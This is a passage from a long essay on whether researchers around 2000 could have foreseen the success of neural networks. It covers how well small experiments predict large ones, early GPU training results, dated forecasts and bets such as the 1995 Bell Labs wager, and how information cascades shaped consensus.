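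The speech researchers had a different reason for distrusting a single comparison. Branwen's argument concerns how much data and computing power a method has, while theirs concerned how much work people had already put into it. A new method can lose for either reason, and more computing power will not by itself replace years of adjustments. The Berkeley networks, for example, lacked a good way to adapt to each speaker.

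Those who made the plea stood to gain from it. Bourlard and Morgan had pioneered the use of neural networks in speech recognition, and Hermansky and Morgan acknowledged that much of the 1996 article concerned approaches that they and Bourlard were then proposing. The plea is also open to the same objection as the trap, since bad ideas raise the error rate too. But Morgan's group later measured how a network's errors changed with its size and the amount of training data, which is a test a sceptic could fairly have asked for. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, whose title plays on that of the 1996 article, reports the results.

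### How well small experiments predict large ones today

Developers of language models now face this problem constantly, because trying every option at full size would cost too much. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, studied it for the choice of training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights and three random starting points for each. They then measured how often, across all pairs of collections, the one that gave better small models also gave better large ones.

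In about 80% of comparisons, the option that did better in models with 150 million weights also did better in models with 1 billion. That is about 240 of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 150 expected from guessing. Because each model's training text grew in proportion to its size, the small models needed only about 2% as much computation as the large ones.

More surprisingly, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from curves fitted to models of several sizes, and none gave better decisions than ranking models of one size with the same amount of computation. They saw many apparent crossings but found it hard to tell real ones from noise. Part of the difficulty may be that extrapolating from a fitted curve magnifies small measurement errors, as the two versions of method B illustrate.

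Learning curves can also be irregular. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) plotted them for standard methods on 265 datasets, mostly tables. In about 14% of cases, error rose significantly at some point as data increased, or fell faster after a slow start. This happened in 28% of curves for small neural networks, 16% for SVMs with Gaussian kernels and only 3% for random forests. An extrapolation from small networks in 2000 would therefore have been less reliable than one from trees.

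The evidence is more mixed for changes to a model's design than for changes to its data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, the recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. A transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a fairly modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early kind of transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350.

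The last figure is uncertain, because none of their models had more than 29 million weights and they acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTMs. The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 is firmer evidence that a small test can greatly understate an advantage. Most other improvements they tested, including newer activation functions, seemed to save about the same proportion at every scale.

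Some changes even look harmful at small scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several that they expected to help mainly in large models. These changes made their smaller model worse, while the larger one performed about as well as the standard design. The disadvantage shrank with size, but none of the changes clearly beat the standard design at the sizes tested. They also cite earlier work on speech in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale.

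A method's advantage at small scale can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the rules for turning gradients into changes in a model's weights. The best new optimizers trained a model with 100 million weights up to 1.4 times as fast as the standard one, but a model with 1.2 billion weights only 1.1 times as fast. Many published claims of doubled training speed came from comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned version of the standard one. Supporters of an unfashionable method can't assume that it will compare better with its rivals at larger scale.

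Rankings can reverse even without a large change in size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million weights learned more from 36 passes through a small set of text than from 24, but 24 passes were clearly better for a model with 80 million weights.

Current practice reflects these results. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing new language model designs at five computing budgets spanning a hundredfold range. Researchers fit a curve with a floor to each design's results, as in the formula above but with computation in place of n, and then train larger models to see whether the gain lasts. Wang and colleagues note that the smaller runs add little to the total computation.

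### What carries over to whole families of methods

The 80% success rate in *DataDecide* comes from models that shared one design and differed only in their training text. Methods from different families can differ much more in what they can learn, so their curves are more likely to have different slopes and floors. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a comparison of models for engineering simulation, found that the best design for a given task often changed with the amount of data. The curves for trees and logistic regression, which are also from different families, crossed on 15 of the 29 datasets that showed a clear pattern.

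The size of the gap in scale also matters. *DataDecide* predicted rankings across a roughly sevenfold increase in the number of weights. AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 network, and the ImageNet competition supplied about 240 times as many training examples as Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used for each problem in 2006.

The scale researchers worked at may also have influenced which methods they developed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent algorithms may favor large scale because developers were increasing computing power while they designed them. By the same reasoning, people working with a few thousand examples in the 1990s would have kept and refined whatever worked best at that scale.

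The more often small-scale rankings hold at large scale, the more a small-scale loss should have counted against networks. If the small-scale winner also wins at large scale 80% of the time, a loss should lower a 12% estimate of networks' chances to about 3%. At 60%, the estimate falls only to about 8%, and at 50% it stays at 12%. The results for trees and logistic regression are close to 50%, though they probably overstate how unreliable rankings are, because many of those curves began with very small samples. A researcher in 2000 could not have known which figure applied to networks and SVMs, so lowering the estimate to 8% was easier to defend than lowering it to 3%. Even completely unreliable rankings would only have left the estimate at 12%, and a supporter who wanted to raise it needed evidence that networks were improving faster than their rivals.

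## Graphics processors, old networks rerun, and the claim that computing power was the limit

Showing that neural networks gained more from scale than rival methods required training much larger networks, which was too slow for most laboratories until about 2009. Graphics processors, the chips that draw the images in computer games, then made it practical. In a 2012 online lecture, Geoffrey Hinton argued that slow computers had been one of the main reasons networks fell behind.

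### Hinton's explanation and its rivals

Hinton thought backpropagation had struggled with deep networks because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and the initial weights were badly chosen, typically so small that the gradients vanished. He largely rejected the usual account, in which machine learning researchers gave up on backpropagation because it could not make good use of several layers and because SVMs were more reliable.

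He did not apply this to every task. He thought it made sense to try an SVM on noisy data with few attributes and little structure. Images and speech have many attributes and a structure too complicated for a simple model. For these, he thought that with enough computing power it was easier to let backpropagation find the features than to design them by hand.

Hinton's claim that computing power was the main limit needs testing, because he had worked on neural networks for decades and made the claim after they had started to win. The field may instead have mainly lacked techniques or data. If speed was the main limit, an old training method should do much better on a fast computer with the same labelled examples. If techniques were missing, new ones should improve even a small, old network. If data were missing, more examples should help when nothing else changes.

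### The first networks on graphics cards

A graphics processor performs the same simple operation on many numbers at once. This suits neural networks, because most of their computation is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, ran a small network for finding text in pictures about 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro than on an ordinary processor. They sped up the use of a trained network, not the training.

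In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained networks on the MNIST digits. With 1,000 hidden units, an NVIDIA GeForce 6800 Ultra was 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on a Pentium 4. But a better-written software library made the Pentium 2.2 times faster, so the card was then only 1.5 times as fast. An ATI card was seven times as fast as the basic program, but it rounded numbers so coarsely that the trained network made about twice as many errors. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard reported that a graphics processor made convolutional networks 3.1 to 4.1 times faster. Reorganizing the calculation on an ordinary processor had already made them 2.4 to 3.0 times faster.

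Speed-ups this small were no reason to change one's mind about networks. But Steinkraus and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would grow with each generation of cards, because graphics processors were improving faster than ordinary ones. They expected networks in particular to benefit, and ruled out SVMs, decision trees and several other methods because these fetched too much data from memory. They were right about speed but too pessimistic about SVMs, which other researchers trained on graphics processors in 2008, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) note in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Programming the cards also became much easier in 2007, when NVIDIA released CUDA, a general programming language for them. Until then, people had to express their calculations as drawing operations.

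Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 280 to pretrain deep networks. The graphics processor was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core processor, with the largest gains for the largest networks. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. Other networks of the same type from that period had 1.6 to 3.8 million. The experiments measured speed on patches of unlabelled photographs, so they showed that researchers could test far larger networks, but not that larger networks would make fewer errors.

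Even supporters of neural networks disagreed about whether computing speed was the limit. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Andrew Ng recalls that Yoshua Bengio advised him around 2008 to invent algorithms instead of betting on scale. Small experiments at Stanford convinced Ng otherwise, and in 2010 he presented a graph of them in which several kinds of model became more accurate as they grew. Ng was recalling this after his bet had succeeded, but the graph was the kind of evidence Branwen had asked for.

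### A plain network with far more computing power

The most telling result came in March 2010, when Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the same model of card to train plain, fully connected networks on MNIST (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). They could find no earlier work on very big networks of this kind, and asked whether deep networks trained by backpropagation "do not work at all" or "just need more training time".

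Their card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor of 2010. They also noted that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. The card was therefore at least 800 times faster than a processor of the late 1990s. The last column of the table uses this figure to estimate how long each network would have taken then.

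| Hidden layers | Weights | Errors on 10,000 test digits | Training time on the card | Estimated time in the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 49 | 23 hours | 2 years |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 46 | 44 hours | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 41 | 67 hours | 6 years |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 35 | 115 hours | 10 years |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 44 | 108 hours | 10 years |

The best network made 35 errors, a record. Simard's convolutional network had made 40 in 2003, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. But the new network had no built-in information about the layout of an image, and Simard's best network without such information had made 70 errors.

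This was a useful test because little besides computing power had changed. Cireşan and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation, without convolution, pretraining or momentum, on the same 60,000 labelled digits available since 1998. Their initial weights were close to the size given by the old square-root rule. More computing power can therefore explain the improvement, but a new training method or a larger labelled dataset can't. The result also contradicted the common belief that plain backpropagation could not train a network with many layers.

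Part of the training method was newer than 1998. Before every pass, the program distorted the training digits afresh, mostly with a technique that Simard and colleagues had published in 2003, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Computing power was therefore partly a substitute for more data. The benefit of size is also less certain than the record, because some of the fall from 49 errors to 35 with larger networks could be chance. Depth alone did not help, since the network with nine hidden layers did worse than the one with five.

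Speed was not an absolute barrier either. Training the best network took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, about as many as the largest Berkeley speech network had taken in the late 1990s. With hardware like Berkeley's, a group could probably have trained the best network in a month or two. Even an ordinary processor of the late 1990s could have brought a large network's error below 1% in about two months, since the graphics card did this in less than two hours. But few people would have tied up a computer for two months to test a method that most of the field expected to fail.

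In 2011 the same laboratory reduced the error on MNIST to 0.31% by combining several plain networks, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*. It also won that year's traffic sign contest with an error rate of 0.56%, using a group of convolutional networks trained on graphics processors. According to Schmidhuber, who led the laboratory, the best method that did not use a neural network made six times as many errors, which would be a rate of about 3.4%.

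That gap was much more impressive than a difference of a few digits on MNIST, because the rivals still had plenty of room to improve. Schmidhuber concedes that traffic signs are a highly restricted domain, and people design them to be easy to tell apart. But the laboratory soon had results on other images too. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, February 2012) described the general method, and Sevilla and colleagues credit it with improving the best results on several common benchmarks.

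### The breakthrough in speech recognition

The first result in speech came in 2009, when Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, used pretrained deep networks to identify the speech sounds in TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. The networks had up to eight hidden layers, each with a few thousand units. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, recall that the results were only slightly better than those of the best rival system. Researchers at Microsoft compared the two systems' mistakes, found them very different, and decided that deep networks deserved further study. In 2010 Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, reported an error rate of 20.5%, the best published result on TIMIT for a system not tuned to individual speakers.

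TIMIT is small, so the Microsoft researchers moved to harder tasks, first 24 hours of spoken business searches and then 309 hours of telephone conversations. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported that a deep network reduced the word error rate on a public benchmark from 27.4% to 18.5%. In a short paper with the same title, Yu, Seide and Li (2012) added that the network made 26% to 32% fewer errors than the conventional recognizer on four other tests. The network also matched the group's best conventional system, which had trained on more than six times as much speech and adapted to each speaker. This was a stronger comparison than in some forecasting studies of the 1990s, which tested networks against weak models.

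More computing power made this possible, but it was not the only change. When Yu and colleagues put the same number of weights into a single hidden layer, the error rate was about five points higher. The deep network beat the conventional recognizer by 7.5 to 10.1 points on the five tests, so at least about half of that lead depended on having many layers. The new network also chose among 9,304 categories of sound, while the Berkeley networks had used 54. Researchers had long assumed that a network could not learn to distinguish thousands.

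Labelled data, however, had hardly grown. The 309 hours were only about twice what the Berkeley group used in 1998. Hinton's claim that datasets had been hundreds of times too small therefore does not fit this breakthrough, though larger datasets did improve later systems.

His own papers on speech give a more balanced explanation than his lecture. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by four research groups, concluded that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms had been adequate two decades earlier. Deng and colleagues list greater depth, sensible initial weights, faster hardware and more output categories as reasons for the later success. They also describe a mistake that faster hardware alone would not have corrected. Researchers abandoned convolutional networks for speech despite early promise,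 probably because they had slid the filters across time instead of frequency. Sliding them across frequency makes a network less sensitive to differences between speakers' voices.

Slow computers also made it harder to discover techniques. According to Deng and colleagues, training was so slow, even on graphics processors, that the first successful groups could not tell which parts of their method mattered. Later experiments showed that with enough labelled speech, pretraining helped mainly by setting the initial weights to about the right size.

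### The 1989 network on a modern laptop

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested the competing explanations another way, by rebuilding the Bell Labs zip code network with 9,760 weights. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation, while his version took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. He then changed the training method step by step, keeping the network about the same size. The times in the table are estimates of how long each version would have taken on the original workstation.

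| Version | Test error | Training time in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5.00% | 3 days |
| Karpathy's copy | 4.09% | 3 days |
| With a modern measure of error | 4.38% | 3 days |
| Also with a modern optimizer | 3.59% | 3 days |
| Also with digits shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% | 8 days |
| Also with dropout and a newer activation function | 1.59% | 12 days |
| Karpathy's copy with 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291 | 2.74% | 3 months |
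| All the changes and 50,000 digits | 1.25% | Not reported |

(Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which reduces overfitting.)

Modern techniques removed about 60% of the errors with only four times as much training, so a network the size of the 1989 one could have done much better on the computers of its time. More than half of that improvement came from shifting the digits and training for longer, neither of which required a later discovery. This is good evidence that missing techniques mattered as well as slow computers.

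Extra data also helped, but a laboratory with more labelled digits would have needed a faster computer to make full use of them. The run with 50,000 digits went through them 100 times, which took about 30 times as many training steps as in 1989. Finding the techniques would also have taken computing time. Karpathy's sequence of improvements would have taken about a month to run in 1989, even though he already knew what to try.

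The exact figures deserve some caution. The original digits appear to be lost, so Karpathy substituted MNIST digits shrunk to the same size, and he had to guess some details of the network. Either could explain why his copy did better than the original. He also reused the same 2,007 test digits to judge each change, which makes the final error rates look somewhat too low. The network was very small and the task was easy. He found few further gains without enlarging the network, and concluded that someone sent back to 1989 with modern knowledge would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

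### How much computing power researchers used

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the computation used to train 123 notable machine learning systems since 1952. Until 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with the improvement in chips. From 2010 it doubled about every six months. Ordinary chips were improving far more slowly, so researchers must have been spending more on each system or using hardware that suited networks better. The estimate for the earlier period rests on only 19 systems, and the choice of notable systems is partly subjective, but these problems are too small to explain the difference between the two rates.

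The record fits Hinton's claim in one respect. At the earlier rate, computation grows a thousandfold in about 18 years, so anyone who knew in 1990 that computers were a thousand times too slow could have predicted roughly when success would come. But nobody in 1990 could have known that the factor was a thousand rather than ten or a million, so Hinton could say "thousands of times too slow" only afterwards.

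The limit also seems to have been partly a matter of choice. The trend for ordinary systems reached about 2 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations in 2010. The largest Berkeley speech network had used more than that over a decade earlier, with 10¹⁵ weight updates. A group determined enough to build or buy special hardware could run larger experiments, but few researchers had a strong enough reason to try.

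### When the evidence became strong enough

Graphics processors gave sceptics little reason to change their minds before 2010, because the published results were mainly about speed. After that the evidence built up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer still gave networks a 12% chance of becoming the dominant method at the start of 2010, and judged each new result by how much more probable it was if networks were going to succeed:

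- The plain network's record on digits, twice as probable, raises the estimate to 21%.
- The one-third cut in speech errors, five times as probable, raises it to 58%.
- The traffic sign victory, only twice as probable because it came from the same laboratory as the digit record, raises it to 73%.

The speech results deserve the most weight because the task was hard, the competing method was strong, and speech researchers already used the benchmark. Given these numbers, an attentive observer should have thought by the end of 2011, almost a year before AlexNet, that networks would probably succeed.

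Speech researchers changed their minds about neural networks between 2009 and early 2012, according to Sevilla and colleagues. It helped that a group could test a deep network by replacing one component of its existing recognizer and leaving the rest largely unchanged.

Vision researchers had weaker evidence, because they worked on everyday photographs rather than digits or traffic signs, but they had less excuse for not testing whether networks would work on those photographs. Cireşan and colleagues had already cited work from 2009 that made convolutional networks about 100 times faster on graphics processors, and the ImageNet competition had supplied more than a million labelled photographs since 2010. A vision laboratory with doubts about networks could have tried at least a smaller version of the AlexNet experiment in 2010 or 2011, using a graphics card made for computer games.

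## Forecasts and bets made at the time

A few people wrote down predictions about neural networks long before graphics cards made large experiments cheap. Dated predictions are useful because nobody can adjust them afterwards, and because readers can check whether the people who proved right had good reasons or reasons that later turned out to be wrong.

### The Bell Labs bets

On March 14, 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik signed a sheet of paper with two bets on it, each for a fancy dinner. Yann LeCun signed as a witness. Jackel headed the Bell Labs department where both convolutional networks and SVMs had taken shape. The terms were:

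1. Jackel bet that by March 14, 2000, people would understand quantitatively why big neural networks did well on large datasets, with clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they would not, and would still win if he worked out the theory himself.
2. Vapnik bet that by March 14, 2005, nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel bet that he was wrong.

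Each man lost the bet he had proposed. On the first bet, Bartlett's 1998 theorem supplied conditions and bounds, but the bounds were far too loose to explain the results. Bottou (2023), a former member of Jackel's department, still reported only partial progress in his slides, including mathematical descriptions that hold in limits "not very interesting in practice". On the second, people were still using networks of the 1995 kind in the early 2000s to read a sizeable share of American cheques, and Simard's group set its 2003 record on digits with a convolutional network much like LeCun's.

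Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues presented the sheet to students as a "historical document" in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning Lecture 13a*. Hinton said in the lecture that both men had been wrong, because small computers and small datasets had held networks back, not a missing theory or a basic flaw. That is a fair criticism of Vapnik's prediction, but it is less relevant to Jackel's, which failed because the theory was harder than he expected.

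In the first bet, both men took for granted that big networks worked on large datasets and disagreed only about whether anyone would soon know why. They knew the results well, since that same year they and nine colleagues published *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), a comparison of methods for reading handwritten digits.

LeCun described Vapnik's reasons in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014). By his account, Vapnik thought SVMs had a clear way to control how flexibly they fitted the training data, and worried that neural networks had nothing as good. LeCun replied that being able to compute complicated functions with limited computation mattered more. He thought kernel methods that compared raw pixels were far too inefficient for images, and later made this argument with Bengio.

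Later results mostly favored LeCun. Tests on the cluttered photographs of toys supported his argument about pixels, and networks went on to succeed without the kind of control Vapnik wanted. But LeCun was a party to the argument and recalled it after his side had won. According to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), Vapnik acknowledged that deep learning performed impressively on practical problems but still regarded it as brute force.

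The fact that Vapnik lost his bet in 2005 was also weak evidence that networks would become dominant. Jackel needed only a few sensible people to be using them, which could happen even if networks always remained a minority method.

### Moravec's extrapolation of computing power

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that cheap computers powerful enough for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. The argument went roughly like this:

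1. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
2. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue. Scaling up by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
3. If a good personal computer of 1998 ran about a billion instructions a second, it had to become 100,000 times faster, which takes about 17 doublings. At 18 months each, that is 25 years, or 2023.

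The hardware Moravec forecast arrived almost exactly on time. A gaming graphics card that NVIDIA released in 2022 performs about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second. Moravec also assumed that nobody would give AI researchers supercomputers until they had shown that AI worked, so progress would have to wait for machines they could afford. AlexNet fits this assumption well, since its inventors trained it on two gaming cards.

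Some of the precision was luck. Scaling by weight is crude, and a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would have moved the date by ten years. Moravec's forecasts for robots were too early. He expected machines that could dust and take out the rubbish by about 2010. He also paid little attention to training, which takes far more computation than running the finished network.

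Moravec's forecast was weak evidence about neural networks in particular, even for someone who accepted all its numbers, because faster computers help all methods. An SVM researcher could have agreed with Moravec and kept working on kernels.

### What supporters and sceptics predicted

Few other forecasts from before 2012 were specific enough to check. These are some of the clearer statements:

| Year | Who | Claim | Result by late 2026 |
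|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Claude Shannon | Brain-like networks have a long-range future, but probably few spectacular results in the next decade or two | Right |
| 2006 | Jürgen Schmidhuber | The gaps between history's most notable events are shrinking, apparently to nothing within a few decades | Not yet due |
| 2007 | Geoffrey Hinton | Training one layer at a time on unlabelled data can overcome the problems of deep networks | Deep networks won, but mostly without this method |
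| 2007 | Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun | Nobody can keep designing features by hand for thousands of kinds of objects | Right on ImageNet |
| 2008 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | After 30 years without producing real AI, networks are not a revolutionary new idea | Fair as history, but a poor guide to the next decade |
| 2011 | Shane Legg | There is an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Not yet due |

Supporters' predictions that neural networks would succeed held up better than their reasons. In 2007 Hinton blamed the disappointments of the 1980s on slow training and a shortage of labelled data, and proposed pretraining as the remedy. *Deep Neural Networks* (Bochman, 2017), a set of notes on Hinton's lectures, adds the old worry about poor local minima. LeCun, Bengio and Andrew Ng also believed in pretraining. LeCun told Mitchell on the podcast series *Machine Learning* that they were all "obsessed"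 with unsupervised learning and were surprised when better activation functions and a few other tricks made it unnecessary. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs without pretraining. Learning from unlabelled data returned later in language models, but those train all their layers together.

A sceptic in 2007 who doubted that pretraining was the key to AI would therefore have been right about the argument but wrong about the method. Shane Legg, who helped found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, is a similar case. He relied partly on the growth of computing power, which continued, and partly on recent discoveries about the brain, which contributed little to today's language models. In his 2006 paper, Schmidhuber put much of his hope in mathematically optimal problem solvers, which played no part in the successes of 2012. He also asked whether history only seems to speed up because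 people remember recent events in more detail.

Some sceptics also correctly identified scale as an obstacle. Marvin Minsky built a small network in 1951 but later gave up on the approach. Liu quotes him explaining in 1981 that he had decided either the idea was bad or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", which he could not afford. AlexNet had about 650,000. Shannon, the founder of information theory, also pointed out in 1963 that the brain had billions of neurons, while simulated networks had a few thousand at best. He thought a breakthrough in neurophysiology might bring results sooner, but the revival of neural networks in the 1980s owed more to a better training procedure and faster computers than to neurophysiology.

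Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, is harder to judge. In a 2008 essay he described networks as "failing" for 30 years, but explained that he meant "not yet succeeding" and that no particular conclusion followed. He was mainly mocking people who still marketed an old idea as a rebellion. Readers disagree about whether he misjudged networks or only their publicity. He also objected that nobody understood the inner workings of networks well enough to trust a powerful one. That objection has held up better, but it concerned safety and was not a reason to expect networks to fail. In a 2023 talk he still called networks inscrutable, though by then he thought they might be at most two breakthroughs away from surpassing humans.

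### Earlier promises

Supporters of neural networks had made similar promises long before 1995. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The story followed a demonstration in which a program learned, after about 50 attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

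The boom of the late 1980s brought similar forecasts. Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, described the promise of a computer that would recognize objects by sight, understand speech, learn by example and help to explain the brain. The foreword to a study for DARPA predicted that networks would be the next major advance in computing. Seymour Papert, who had written a critical book on perceptrons with Minsky, made up a fairy tale about the field's history. In The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, he conceded that networks had become computer science's new favourite.

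Grand claims also accompanied the most solid results. In *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, the historian Harry Law describes how the laboratory's researchers, executives and spokespeople used the language of neurophysiology to present digit readers as reproducing feats of perception. In the online notebook *neural nets*, a former Berkeley student recalls that the press of the early 1990s made it sound as if Hinton and his students were going to take over the world. In April 1995, six weeks after the Bell Labs bets, *Cunning humans, selfless machines* (Salt, 1995) attacked the network researcher Igor Aleksander for claiming to have a theory of artificially conscious machines.

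Supporters of other approaches had been just as confident. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, to find out whether earlier hype was a reason to distrust new forecasts. The review includes Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an intelligence explosion in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994.

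Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how wild the early forecasts were. In 1970 a magazine attributed the most notorious one to Minsky, who denied having made it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. Most researchers were careful after about 1973. The record therefore gave people good reason to distrust sweeping claims about intelligence, but less reason to doubt a researcher who said a network could read cheques.

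Expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supplied, are the most instructive comparison because they succeeded commercially. By 1986 one of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. Yet expert systems did not lead to general AI. A 1982 article in *Fortune* had warned of the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of concluding from a simple program's success that a truly intelligent one will follow. A sceptic in 1996 could reasonably have applied this warning to a network that read cheques.

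However, some criticisms of expert systems would also have ruled out neural networks, the method that eventually won. In 1984 Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank complained that expert systems rested mostly on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and the same was largely true of AlexNet.

### How much an advocate's confidence was worth

Advocates know more about their method than outsiders do, so their opinion is some evidence. But nearly every method has confident advocates, since people who lack confidence work on something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of methods with a great future have confident advocates and so do 80% of the others. A confident forecast should then raise a 12% estimate of neural networks' chances only to about 13%. The estimate should rise even less if the advocate has announced breakthroughs before. In a story people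 tell about Hinton, his daughter sighs, "Oh, Dad, not again," when he comes home and announces that he has worked out how the brain works.

A narrow prediction that someone can soon check deserves more attention. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues predicted that graphics processors would pull further ahead of ordinary processors, and within five years they had. This gave outsiders a reason to take the group's next prediction more seriously, although it did not prove that larger networks would be more accurate.

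Such records are scarce because researchers rarely commit themselves. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker report in *Betting on Bets* that they spent three years asking AI researchers for scientific bets. Everyone approved of the idea, but they got almost no bets. The Bell Labs sheet is therefore unusual, but two bets between two colleagues are too few to show which side had better judgment.

The surviving forecasts are also unrepresentative. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 predictions about human-level AI and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Only three predictions dated from between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power, and two were Moravec's. Muehlhauser suspected that collectors who knew more machine learning researchers would have found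 a different set.

The forecasts people remember are also a biased sample. If 20 research programmes each had a confident champion in 1995, the champion of whichever one succeeded would now be remembered for being right, and few people would look up the other 19. Sceptics tend to be remembered for their failed predictions, which make better stories. For example, it is easy to remember that Vapnik expected networks to disappear and forget that he won the other bet.

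Advocates' actions were not much easier to interpret than their statements. LeCun stopped working on networks in about 1996, a year after witnessing the bets, and spent some five years on compressing images of documents. By his own account, he stopped mainly because AT&T's break-up had cut his group off from the engineers who sold the cheque readers, and because other researchers had lost interest. An outsider might have concluded instead that he had lost faith. He returned to networks in 2002, when they were deeply unfashionable. He risked a good deal by doing so, which made his return better evidence of his sincerity than any forecast.

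It was still weak evidence that he was right. By 2002 most researchers with only moderate confidence in networks had moved to other methods, and those who remained had stayed confident through a decade of disappointing results. They would have agreed about as much even if networks had been a dead end.

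## Peer review, funding and careers: was the consensus independent evidence?

Agreement among the sceptics is as hard to interpret as agreement among the believers. By about 2000 far more machine learning researchers doubted neural networks than believed in them, and an outsider could reasonably have treated that as evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the researchers had judged networks for themselves rather than followed reviewers, teachers or colleagues.

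### How two opinions can become a hundred

Economists call one way this happens an information cascade. Suppose researchers choose one after another between networks and SVMs. Each has privately run a small test, which points to the better method two times out of three. Everyone can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their test results. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own test.

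1. The first researcher's test favors SVMs, so she chooses SVMs.
2. The second researcher's test also favors SVMs, so he makes the same choice. If it had favored networks, he would have chosen networks.
3. The third researcher's test favors networks. But she can infer that two earlier tests favored SVMs, and two tests outweigh one, so she chooses SVMs.
4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have chosen SVMs whatever her test showed, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also chooses SVMs, as does everyone after him.

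A hundred researchers can end up using SVMs because of two tests. Although each researcher reasons correctly, the group in this example settles on the worse method 20% of the time. If all hundred had published their tests and chosen the method that most of the tests favored, they would almost never have chosen the worse one.

Researchers can also reach the same opinion without copying one another, because they have read the same papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives networks a 12% chance of becoming the dominant method and then learns that ten respected colleagues have given up on them. Suppose also that a colleague judging independently is half as likely to give up on networks if they are going to become dominant as if they are not.

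| How the ten colleagues reached their view | Researcher's new estimate |
|---|---|
| Each judged from separate evidence | 0.01% |
| Two judged from separate evidence and eight followed them | 3% |
| All relied on papers the researcher had already taken into account | 12% |

### What happened to papers at NIPS and CVPR

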